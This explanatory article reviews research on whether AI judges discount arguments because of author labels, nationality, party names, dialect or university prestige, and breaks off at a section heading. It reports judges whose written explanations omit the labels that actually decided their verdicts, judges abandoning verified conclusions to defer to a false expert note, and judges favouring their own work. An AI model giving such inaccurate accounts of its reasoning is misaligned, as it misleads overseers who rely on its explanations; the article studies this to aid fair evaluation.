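# Do AI judges discount arguments that carry outgroup vocabulary or affiliation markers?

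## What it means to discount an argument, and how it is measured

An AI judge is a language model that scores a text, or chooses between texts, in place of a human grader. Developers use AI judges to rank other models, grade answers against a rubric and produce comparisons for training new models. The judges learned from text written by people, who often think better or worse of an argument depending on who makes it. An AI judge discounts an argument when a sign of the author's identity makes its verdict less favorable, even though the argument is the same.

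Take a short argument about traffic:

> The city should close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays. In last summer's trial, injuries fell from nine to two and the shops took in as much money as before.

A second copy has exactly these words and, underneath, the line "written by a person from China". A third makes the same case in slang:

> City needs to shut Mill Street to cars on Saturdays, no cap. When they tried it last summer, injuries went from nine to two and the shops still made the same bread.

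If the task is to rate how well the argument supports its conclusion, all three copies deserve the same mark because they share the same claim, figures and inference. A judge that gives the copy with the line about China a lower mark is responding to that line. A low mark for the slang copy is harder to interpret, because the judge may be penalising slang itself, misreading "bread" as loaves, or following an instruction to reward formal prose. If the task is instead to judge whether injuries really fell from nine to two, the source of the figure matters, and "written by the city's road safety engineer" would be a fair reason to rate the claim as more likely to be true.

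A cue is any sign of the author's identity that doesn't change the content. It is called an author label if it is stated alongside the text, like the line about China, and an affiliation marker if it appears in the text itself, like a party name, slang or a favoured term.

### How AI judges work

In single-score judging, the model reads one text, usually with a list of criteria, and returns a number. In pairwise judging, it reads two texts and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise choice as central to collecting preference data, and single scores as the natural form for grading and giving feedback to students.

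The format also affects what a test for bias can detect. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 questions, each with two good answers, and repeated every judgment 50 times in both formats. The average scores of the two answers differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, with no significant difference overall. The same judges still picked winners when asked to choose. A cue could therefore change many close pairwise choices while hardly moving the average score, so two studies of the same judge could both be right even if one reported a large bias and the other a negligible one. A single score also had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so one score would not reveal a half-point penalty.

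A reward model gives a text a numerical score, and developers use these scores to train another model to produce text that scores well. To build a reward model, developers usually have people or AI judges pick the better of two answers, then train it to give the chosen answer the higher score. A judge's discount can enter through the choices or through the scores.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Ordinary training on human feedback relies on people noticing mistakes. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that subtle errors and selective evidence become harder to notice as models become more capable than their supervisors. They add that supervisors' prior beliefs can impair their judgment, even on questions they think they understand.

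One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, human or machine, picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than telling the truth when an opponent has every incentive to expose a false case. In Rahman and colleagues' version, the debaters spoke in turn for three rounds and the judge could question either of them. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In both setups the judge sees the evidence largely through the arguments, so a judge that reacts to the arguer's vocabulary has little other information to correct that reaction.

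### What "outgroup" can mean for a model

A person's outgroup is any group they do not belong to or side with. A language model has no nationality and does not vote, so "outgroup" needs a definition each time. This research uses the word in three senses, which require different tests.

One kind of outgroup is a group that the training data portrays negatively. If the text a model learned from disparages a dialect or a nationality, the model may reproduce that prejudice, which comes from the people who wrote the text and doesn't involve any loyalty on the model's part. The resulting penalty would probably appear whatever the argument concludes.

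A group can also be an outgroup because it opposes views the model has learned. For example, conservatives are an outgroup in this sense for a model whose policy answers lean left. To test for this, a researcher has to measure the model's opinions first, then check whether the penalty grows as the group's opinions get further from the model's. The argument's conclusion has to stay the same across group labels, or disagreement with the conclusion will look like hostility to the group.

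Finally, a user can give the model a persona by writing an identity into its instructions. A model told "you are a Republican" has Democrats as its outgroup for as long as the instruction lasts. Rahman and colleagues built judges of this kind, with demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19 modelled on people's. The natural test for such judges is to swap the persona and see whether the penalty shifts to the other group's arguments.

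An author can be outgroup in one of these senses but not in another. A conservative law professor may have high standing in the training data and still be an opponent of a left-leaning model. A persona experiment also doesn't establish how the model treats either party when nobody has assigned it a side.

### Matched pairs

The standard test for a discount uses a matched pair, two versions of one argument that differ only in the cue. The judge may score each version separately. More often, it compares two different arguments, each with a label, and then compares them again with the labels swapped.

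The idea comes from research on people. In a 1960 experiment in Montreal, bilingual speakers recorded the same passage in French and in English, and listeners rated the recordings as if each came from a different man. None appeared to notice hearing some voices twice. The voice and message stayed the same, so any difference in ratings had to come from the language. Audit studies of discrimination similarly vary signals such as names.

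Political psychologists did the same with parties. In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) showed liberal and conservative students an invented news report about a welfare plan. The plan was either more generous or harsher than any real programme, and Cohen varied which party in Congress backed it. On a seven-point scale, liberals gave the plan 5.46 when they read that Democrats supported it and 3.15 when they read that Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without. The content of the plan had no direct effect on either group, and the students rated party opinion among the weakest influences on their view. The politicians quoted in the report also said different things in the two versions, so the experiment was not a perfect matched pair.

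Matched pairs need several controls when the judge is an AI. The simplest is to run every comparison in both orders, because a response's position can affect the judge's choice. One of Yagubyan's two judges favoured the response listed as A on 21 of 29 questions, although Yagubyan acknowledges that some of this may be self-preference, because a model from the judge's own family wrote those responses. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also controls for token bias, a preference for one answer symbol over another, regardless of what it stands for. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses a stricter check, giving the judge two identical texts under different labels so that quality cannot explain the choice.

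A study also needs a control for noise, because a judge can change its verdict when nothing else has changed. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict on the same question. Those runs also shuffled the order of the answers, so the figure includes some sensitivity to order. Setting the sampling randomness to zero reduced the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of chat questions gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

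The obvious solution is to repeat each judgment. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had each item judged three times without the cue and three times with it, then compared the two majority verdicts. Three runs per condition is a reasonable minimum, but it may be too few for close contests. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to have a 95% probability of matching the 50-run verdict, and that even 50 were too few for the most unstable questions.

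An author label leaves the text of an argument untouched, but a rewrite into slang or dialect alters nearly every sentence and can also change its meaning. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite prompts in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and had a native speaker review the results. Such a review catches bad rewrites but doesn't show whether the judge understood the good ones. To check that, a researcher can have the judge restate the argument before marking it. If the restatement is wrong, the judge has misread the text, and a low mark is not evidence of how it treats the group.

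A clean pair tests one cue, not every way of signalling a group. Tonneau and colleagues signalled race to three models through first names, explicit descriptions, earlier conversations and dialect, and recorded how each cue changed the models' health, salary and legal advice. When the kind of cue was the same, the changes for Black and White users were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.98. Across different kinds of cue for the same group, the correlation was about 0.66, and dialect agreed least with the other cues, at about 0.49. The models were giving advice rather than judging arguments, so these correlations can't be assumed to hold for judges. Still, a study that finds no penalty for names has not ruled out a penalty for dialect.

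### Flips and net shift

Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of arguments, A and B, and two labels, "resident" and "newcomer". The judge compares each pair once with A as the resident and B as the newcomer, and once with the labels exchanged. The verdicts come out like this:

| Winner when A is "resident" | Winner when A is "newcomer" | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40 |
| B | B | 35 |
| A | B | 20 |
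| B | A | 5 |

Swapping the labels doesn't change the winner in 75 pairs. In 20 pairs the argument carrying "resident" wins both times, and in 5 the argument carrying "newcomer" does, so 25 verdicts flip. Argument A wins 60 times as the resident's and 45 times as the newcomer's. This 15-point difference is the net verdict shift, the change in how often a text wins when its cue is swapped. Shifts for and against the text count with opposite signs, so they offset each other.

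Both figures are correct, but neither can be worked out from the other. A net shift of 15 could come from 15 flips all in one direction, or from 50 one way and 35 the other. A total of 25 flips could produce a net shift anywhere from 25 points for residents to 25 points against them. A reader needs both numbers to recover the underlying counts. Half their sum is the number of flips towards the favoured label (20), and half their difference is the number away from it (5).

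The literature does not consistently distinguish the share of verdicts that change from the net change in how often a response wins. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a cue-swapping study of six judges, defines its "verdict shift rate" as the proportion of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but its tables give the difference in how often the first response wins. Some of the entries are negative, which a proportion cannot be. *The Silent Judge* (2025) has the same mismatch. Readers who compare these tables with a paper that counts flips will tend to underestimate how many verdicts the labels changed. Brown and colleagues use another measure, the "harmful flip rate", which is the share of verdicts correct without the cue that become wrong with it. This measure counts changes in only one direction, is calculated from fewer verdicts, and requires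 a known right answer, which most arguments about policy lack.

Random flips should fall about equally on both sides, so noise inflates the flip count but largely cancels in the net. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two runs of one judge agreed on 71 of 82 items. At that rate, 100 pairs would produce about 13 flips without any label, or about half of the 25 in the example. The imbalance is therefore better evidence of a label effect than the flip count is. If each of the 25 flips were a coin toss, a split as lopsided as 20 to 5 would occur about four times in a thousand.

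Real effects can also cancel out in the net shift. A judge might favour residents on traffic and newcomers on housing, producing a net shift of zero even though the label changed dozens of verdicts. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), which studies moral dilemmas, tests each cue in both directions and finds cases of backfire, where a cue pushes choices away from the option it favours. It also runs the condition without cues a second time to estimate ordinary drift. Comparing the flip count with a baseline of this kind shows whether verdicts change more often than drift would explain, and breaking the net shift down by topic can reveal effects that cancel overall.

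### When the author is evidence

Not every shift is a fault, because the source of an argument is sometimes relevant. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, observe that some settings require an argument to be judged on its content alone, while in others a sensible reader has to consider where it came from. Medical advice from a doctor, for example, deserves more weight than the same advice from an anonymous blog. They express this through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. How far a report should change a belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Doubt about the source moves that ratio towards 1, the value at which the report gives no reason to revise the belief.

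The effects of source and content multiply, and doubt about the source limits how far even a strong argument can move a reader. In an illustrative case, a reliable source is right 90% of the time, an unreliable one is right half the time, and the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that this source is reliable. The source then has a 74% chance of reporting the claim if it is true (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) and a 26% chance if it is false. The ratio is a little under 3, compared with 9 for a source known to be reliable. If reliable sources were never wrong, the ratio would rise only to 4, so a reader who started at even odds could not become more than 80% confident in the claim, however good the evidence.

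People's intuitions roughly match this. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 school students four short dialogues, each on a different topic, and asked how convinced the listener in each should be. In the dialogue about a new drug, the speaker called it safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The speaker had read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Each student saw all four combinations of source and quantity, one per topic. A more reliable source and more evidence each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

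Whether an AI judge should take an expert's label into account therefore depends largely on its task. If the judge has to estimate whether a claim is true and cannot check it, the label is evidence, and ignoring it would be a mistake. The label adds nothing when the judge is rating reasoning that is entirely on the page, since the judge can read that reasoning for itself. Many real arguments fall in between because they rest on some fact that the reader has to take on trust, like the injury figures for Mill Street. The label may then properly affect whether the judge believes the figures, but it has no bearing on whether the conclusion follows from them.

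A relevant label can also get too much weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) provides a standard for judging this. If a source names the right answer to a four-option question with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, Bayes' rule implies that the log-odds of the named answer should rise by log(3*r*/(1 − *r*)). This is zero when *r* is 25%, the level of chance. The two models tested, from the Qwen and Gemma families, did not follow this rule as the stated accuracy varied.

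Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found something similar with real news sites. The 13 models they tested were near chance at shifting their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. So although expertise can be evidence, a shift towards an expert label is not always justified. It was clearly an error in Brown and colleagues' study, where judges could inspect the finished work with tools, yet a false note that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of correct judgments. When the two Claude judges failed, they had mostly verified the work and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note.

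Party labels are a difficult case because they convey information as well as loyalty. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that party-cue experiments often cannot show that loyalty distorted anyone's reasoning, because changing the endorser also changes other things that bear on the judgment. In Cohen's study, for example, party backing changed what students assumed the welfare plan would do. In more recent experiments, summarised in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), giving American adults clear details of a policy weakened the party label's effect, while conditions that demanded more mental effort had no measurable effect. It seems that at least part of the label's effect comes from people using it as a stand-in for missing facts. Researchers can test AI judges the same way, by supplying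 the facts that a party name might otherwise suggest and measuring how much of the shift in judgment remains.

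## Labels that say who wrote the argument

Author labels are the easiest cues to study because they leave the text unchanged. Germani and Spitale (2025) used them to test the effect of nationality in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models write short statements on disputed topics, then had the same models rate the statements. The statements usually came with a line about who wrote them, and most of these lines were false.

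### "A person from China"

The four models were o3-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek Reasoner from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Grok 2 from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. The versions tested date from November 2024 to January 2025. Each model wrote 50 one-paragraph statements about the right position to hold on each of 24 topics, from vaccine mandates and climate policy to Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800 statements.

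Every model then rated every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The blind condition gave no author. The other nine named the author as "a person", as a person from China, France or the United States, as an unspecified language model, or as one of the four models, identified along with its country. The prompt asked the model to rate its agreement with the text from 0 to 1 and give a very short explanation.

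Without an author label, average agreement with the arguments was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. Adding the label "a person from China" lowered the average for all four judges. DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points.

This average combines topics where the label made no visible difference, such as the environment, with others where it made a large one. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza), agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

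Some single statements lost nearly all their support:

| What the statement argued | Judge | Rating for "a person" | Rating with a nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a sovereign, independent state | DeepSeek | 85% | 0% (China) |
| The media should be free and independent | DeepSeek | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Russia is in the wrong in Ukraine | DeepSeek | 95% | 15% (China) |
| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (USA) |

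Germani and Spitale picked these cases as illustrations, and they are far from typical. DeepSeek's average drop on Ukraine, for instance, was 23 points, compared with 80 for the statement in the table.

### A mismatch between speaker and view

The explanations that came with the ratings suggest why some were low. When the Taiwan statement was attributed to "a person", DeepSeek discussed how well the argument held together and added that it left out the complexities of the One-China policy, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. When the statement was attributed to a Chinese person, DeepSeek rejected it because a Chinese person would be expected to support that policy. The reasons given for the low ratings in the other three cases were similar. For example, a Chinese author's defence of a free press was said to conflict with China's state-controlled media, and an American's case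 for public healthcare was said not to fit the American system.

Germani and Spitale conclude that the models penalised arguments that didn't match the view they associated with the speaker's country. They regard this as a procedural shortcut rather than xenophobia. They suggest that training may have contributed, if it rewarded models for seeming politically sensitive or for echoing official positions.

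The differences between topics support this account. If a model were simply biased against Chinese authors, it should agree with them less on renewable energy as well as on Taiwan. On Gaza, the effect reversed slightly. DeepSeek agreed 1.2 points more with statements attributed to a Chinese author than with unlabelled ones, and 1.5 points less with statements attributed to an American. On healthcare, mainly American authors lost support. The account is less convincing for pandemic rules and public health, where the Chinese label also lowered agreement, although it isn't obvious what view the models would have associated with a Chinese author.

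A better test would include statements that take the other side. If a judge penalises mismatches between author and position, the claim that Taiwan belongs to China should do at least as well when attributed to a Chinese author as when the author is unspecified. If the judge is prejudiced against Chinese authors, that claim should lose support too. The experiment could not separate these predictions well, because the models had all argued for the position they considered right, and they largely agreed with one another.

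A mismatch penalty is still a discount, and it falls on people who disagree with their own government or with the majority around them. DeepSeek's shortcut would most penalize a Chinese writer who defends press freedom, and it might not at all penalize one who repeats the official line.

### How far agreement fell on Taiwan

*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, puts DeepSeek's loss of agreement at "up to 75 percent" on geopolitical topics like Taiwan's sovereignty. The average drop for Taiwan in the preprint is smaller and works out to about 51 points. Agreement fell by a mean of 24.4 points across three international topics with equal numbers of statements, falling 23.2 points on Ukraine and rising 1.2 on Gaza.

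DeepSeek's blind agreement on Taiwan averaged about 79%, so a loss of 51 points is roughly 65% of it, which doesn't match the 75% figure either. "Up to" probably refers to a subset of the statements, and the preprint does report that DeepSeek's drop on international politics was largest for statements written by Grok 2. For the Taiwan topic as a whole, 51 points is the better estimate.

The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in November 2025. Its abstract, reproduced in the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, reports the same design and direction of effect but gives no effect sizes. It describes the finding more narrowly than the preprint, as a bias in the models' "own judgment of agreement with narrative statements".

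### Agreement is not quality

That wording matters because someone can disagree with an argument and still think it is well made. Germani says in the press release that the harsher judgments appeared "even when the argument was logical and well-written", but the models never rated logic or writing separately. DeepSeek might have given the Taiwan statement 0% for agreement and still rated its reasoning highly.

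In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels saying who wrote an argument affect ratings of its logic. They used reader comments on news articles, and half the comments contained a logical fallacy such as a slippery slope or an appeal to tradition. Each of 505 American adults rated the logical accuracy of 32 comments on a five-point scale. Some participants read that a human had written the comments, others that an AI had, and others that a human and an AI had written them together. A control group saw no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels and instructions.

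The human-written label misled people into rating fallacious comments higher, at an average of 3.35 compared with 2.40 when there was no label. Their ratings of sound comments hardly changed. The models' ratings were far more stable. The labels had a small overall effect on them, but no two labels differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The models still distinguished between comments, with Gemini, for example, averaging 3.59 for sound ones and 2.35 for fallacious ones.

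So the objection has some force, because a judge asked about logic may ignore a label that would affect its answer to another question. But Nahar and colleagues deliberately chose politically neutral articles, and their labels gave the judge no reason to expect a particular view from the author. They did not test whether DeepSeek would find fault with the logic of a Chinese author's case for Taiwanese independence.

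In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people and AI judges identical information labelled as written by a human or generated by AI, and both trusted the "human" version more. Eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on the label. The models' attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input feeds into the processing of the rest, was denser on the label than on the content, especially when the label was "human". The models' decisions were also less certain when the label was "AI". Attention alone doesn't prove that a label caused a verdict, but swapping the labels on identical content provides evidence that it did.

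In Germani and Spitale's data, the same distinction had little effect on agreement. Compared with no label, attributing a statement to "an LLM" lowered agreement by less than one point for DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Mistral, and raised it by 0.6 points for o3-mini.

### Education and expertise against race and gender

Some labels can sway a judge even when it is asked about quality. Marioriyad and colleagues asked their six judges to pick the better of two responses, and some labels greatly changed the outcome. The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories. For the factual questions, the instructions told the judge to consider correctness and clarity. A sentence about each author followed the two responses, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field", and the researchers then swapped the sentences.

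The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024 or 2025. The figures below come from the paper's tables, so they are net verdict shifts rather than shares of changed verdicts, which may be higher. For four of the judges, the shifts on the stories were as follows:

| Judge | "Educated" over "uneducated" | "Human" over "LLM" | "Male" over "female" | "Black" over "White" |
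|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 16 | −2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 11 | −2 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 25 | −6 | 4 |

Education had its largest effect on Qwen3, at 74 points. With that judge, the label decided the winner in at least 74 of the 100 pairs of stories. By contrast, the gender shifts were between −6 and 4 points for all the judges, on both stories and factual answers. The race shifts were also small and had no consistent direction across the two datasets. With only 100 pairs per test, shifts this small could reflect noise or a weak preference, so the results rule out a large race or gender effect in these tasks but not a small one.

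The figures for the expert label come from GPT-4o's judgments of factual answers. In *The Silent Judge*, the earlier version of the study, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as coming from an expert and the second as coming from an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer 44% of the time, a shift of 18 points. Replacing "expert" with "human" reduced the shift to 7 points. The researchers rank experts above other humans on this basis, although they never compared the two labels directly.

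The labels mattered more for stories than for factual answers. Llama's education shift was 46 points on the stories and 36 on the answers, and across all judges and labels the average size of the shift was about 23 points on the stories and 18 on the answers. If the judges were using the labels as evidence, the labels should have mattered less for stories, because some deference to experts could be reasonable for factual answers, while a story can be judged from its text alone. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended.

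It is less clear why race and gender had so little effect. One plausible reason is that developers train models specifically to avoid discriminating by race and sex, and give less attention to education. This study did not test that explanation, and its result may not extend to other decisions. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI peer review, cites research in which GPT models recommended rejecting Black mortgage applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates when applications were otherwise identical. It also cites a hiring audit of frontier models that found modest differences in favour of women and non-White candidates. Stating that the author is Black may also have a different effect from implying it through a name or dialect, as Tonneau and colleagues found with models that gave advice.

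### What the explanations leave out

Marioriyad and colleagues counted how often the judges mentioned the labels in the short explanation that came with each verdict. GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku favoured authors labelled "old" by 29 points and Qwen3 by 20, yet no judge mentioned an author's age in any explanation. In the earlier version of the study, which tested two judges, the explanations never cited a label, only qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

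These rates cover every explanation, including those for verdicts the label did not affect, so even a perfectly candid judge would not score 100%. But Qwen3's verdicts on at least 74 of the 100 pairs of stories depended on the education label, and only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. The explanations for most of the verdicts that the label decided must therefore have left it out.

Some judges' explanations mentioned labels more often on the factual questions. Education came up in 76% of Qwen3's explanations there and 58% of Gemma's. But a mention is not a reliable sign of influence either. On the same questions, Qwen3's explanations mentioned the race labels 46% of the time and Gemma's 25%, although their net shifts on race were only −3 and 0. Someone who looked for bias by reading the explanations would have suspected these two judges of racial bias and missed the preference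 for older authors.

DeepSeek's remarks about the One-China policy refer unusually openly to the author's nationality, but here also, a model's explanation of its own rating may not describe what produced it. The variation between topics is better evidence for the mismatch account because it comes from the ratings themselves.

### Universities on research papers

Peer review is a practical case in which judges may see an author's name and employer. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 full papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and rate each from 1 to 10. Half of the papers had been accepted and half rejected. The researchers invented the author details, using a male and a female name for each of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. For each paper, they compared the ratings under every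 pairing of a highly ranked and a lower-ranked university.

All nine models favoured the stronger universities, though most comparisons ended in a tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite showed the largest gap. On rejected papers, it gave the higher rating to the version from the stronger university in 26.9% of comparisons and to the version from the weaker one in 7.6%. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 15.6% and 6.9%. Llama 3.1 70B almost always gave the two versions the same rating.

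A small change in rating can determine whether a borderline paper is accepted. With a stronger university attached, the model QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold and 3.2% of the accepted papers below it. With a weaker university attached, it moved 17.5% of the rejected papers above the threshold and 7.9% of the accepted papers below it.

The gender results were mixed. With MIT as the author's employer, GPT-4o mini rated accepted papers higher under a woman's name in 10.0% of comparisons and under a man's in 7.8%, while Gemini rated them higher under a man's name in 14.7% and under a woman's in 12.5%. Professional standing had clearer effects. Every model more often gave the higher rating to a paper when its author had 100 publications at leading venues than when the author had none. Nearly all the models also favored senior researchers over undergraduates.

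Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that the ratings conceal a stronger preference. Besides the whole-number rating a model gives, they calculated a "soft" rating, the average of all possible ratings weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model assigns a 60% probability to a 6 and 40% to a 5, it reports a 6, but its soft rating is 5.60. If a less prestigious university lowers the probability of a 6 to 55% and raises that of a 5 to 45%, the model still reports a 6, but its soft rating falls to 5.55.

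Soft ratings produce far fewer ties. On accepted papers, Ministral 8B's reported ratings favoured the stronger university in 4.3% of comparisons and the weaker one in 1.5%. Its soft ratings favoured the stronger university in 68.6% and the weaker one in 26.6%. The soft ratings are good evidence that the preference is consistent but little evidence of its size, because a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. The reported ratings are a better guide to the effect on an author whose paper gets a single whole-number mark.

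Some of these reviewers discussed the label openly, unlike the judges in the study by Marioriyad and colleagues. One review included the comment "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign". Another listed an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it might indicate limited resources. A few reviews gave authors from less well-known universities the benefit of the doubt. The researchers quote these as examples and do not measure how often such comments occur.

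The university names gave these models very little relevant information, since the models had the full text of each paper and the researchers had assigned the names without regard to who wrote the paper.

### Newer judges

The judges in the nationality, education and peer-review experiments are one to two generations behind the models of late 2026. No published study seems to have repeated Germani and Spitale's experiment on current models. The closest is Popov's *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), which tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in October. Popov gave them four of his own documents, including an overview of junior chess in Wales and a model answer to an economics exam question, and asked them to mark the writing quality out of ten. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each judge marked each document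 152 times under each of six filenames.

Claude and Gemini marked texts an average of 0.05 points lower, or half a percent of the scale, when the filename contained "Chen" rather than "Sergey". GPT-6.1 showed no average difference. The effects on individual texts were larger and went in both directions. With "Chen" in the filename, Gemini took 0.35 points off an extract from a popular book and added 0.24 to the exam answer, while Claude took 0.28 off the chess overview and added 0.22 to the exam answer. In a follow-up with 90 AI-written texts and two more filenames, less than a fifth of the label-related variation in Claude's marks was consistent from one text to another, compared with a little over 60% for each of the other two judges.

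These results are encouraging about general prejudice against Chinese names, but they do not show that the Taiwan problem is gone. A surname is a weaker signal than "a person from China", Popov asked about writing rather than agreement, and there is no recognised Chinese position on junior chess in Wales. If DeepSeek's penalty came from a mismatch between speaker and view, even a model that still had the problem should show little of it on documents like these.

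Recent models still respond to labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The judges scored identical content 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt described it as their own work rather than another model's.

The effect of a label can also depend on how the judge receives it. In the main experiment, Popov had to put the filename in the prompt along with the text, so he also uploaded one document to Claude as an actual file. A filename crediting Claude had raised the average mark from 3.56 to 4.25 when it appeared in the prompt, but it lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49 when the file was uploaded.

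## Party names and partisan vocabulary

A party name carries more information than most author labels, because parties publish their positions and readers learn what to expect from them. Researchers first tested how party names affect language models by asking the models what a political statement meant. They later asked whether the models supported a proposal, or how strong an argument was.

### Immigration statements in Austria

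In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) tested whether party names affect how people classify political statements for research. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos published between 1986 and 2013, removed all party labels, and then inserted one of four party names, or none, at random. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Ten coders marked each statement as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear towards immigration and multiculturalism.

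The coders chose "positive" more often when a statement carried the Greens' name, and "negative" more often when it carried that of the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties, the Social Democrats and the People's Party, made no difference. (The paper's abstract gives the Freedom Party result the other way round, but a later reanalysis of the data confirms the direction given here.)

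That reanalysis, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement in all five versions. On average, the Greens' name raised the probability of "positive" by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the probability of "negative" by 17.2. Unlike the human coders, the models also reacted to the names of the centre parties. The Social Democrats' name raised "positive" by 6.7 points, and the People's Party's name had a weaker effect towards "negative".

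For a statement of middling tone, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 45.6 points among the language models, about twice the 22-point rise among the human coders. The language models' 13.9-point figure isn't comparable with the human one because it comes from a different statistical model and averages over all the statements, including those too clear for any name to change. The published coefficients imply that, without a party name, GPT-3.5 would label a statement of middling tone neutral about 77% of the time.

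### When the name settles the meaning

A label that changes when the party name is added is not necessarily a mistake. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), the journal version of the study, gives the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could promise either help or a crackdown. Someone who learns that the speaker belongs to the Freedom Party has good reason to suspect a crackdown. The coders were asked to identify the stance a statement conveyed, so the party name is relevant evidence for a sentence like this.

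Statements that mean the same thing whoever makes them would help distinguish bias from the correct use of a party name to interpret an ambiguous statement. One statement in the Austrian set proposes incentives for people with a migration background to train as teachers. Without a party name, the human coders and all the models labeled it positive. If adding the Freedom Party's name changed that label to neutral, ambiguity could not explain the change. A fuller test would add clear statements that contradict the party's reputation, such as a promise to admit more refugees under the Freedom Party's name and a demand to admit fewer under the Greens' name. A model that uses the name only to resolve ambiguity should label these statements the same way with or without it.

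The published results only partly show whether models use party names to interpret unclear statements or distrust some speakers. When GPT-4o saw the Social Democrats' name, it changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, as a reader might when using the name to fill in a missing meaning. But the two OpenAI models also changed positive labels to neutral under the Freedom Party's name more often than the human coders did. That looks more like distrust of the speaker, although a statement that a model labeled positive may still have been unclear. For example, the models gave a positive label to a promise to welcome motivated people "who appreciate our culture and way of life", which the human coders labeled neutral.

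Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with an instruction to ignore the party. The names still shifted the labels about as much as before, and the two left-leaning names shifted them slightly more. Ambiguity about the correct label doesn't explain this result well, because under that instruction the correct label is the one the model would give without a name.

The party pattern disappeared for 200 statements on less divisive subjects, where a reader would have little idea what each party thought. Both explanations predict this, because a party name that creates no expectation can't clarify a statement or make it suspect.

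The Austrian experiments do not measure whether models discount arguments, because a "negative" label shows how a model interprets a sentence, not how strong the argument is. They also used models from 2024 or earlier. Later studies measure support instead of meaning, and one measures argument strength.

### Parliamentary motions

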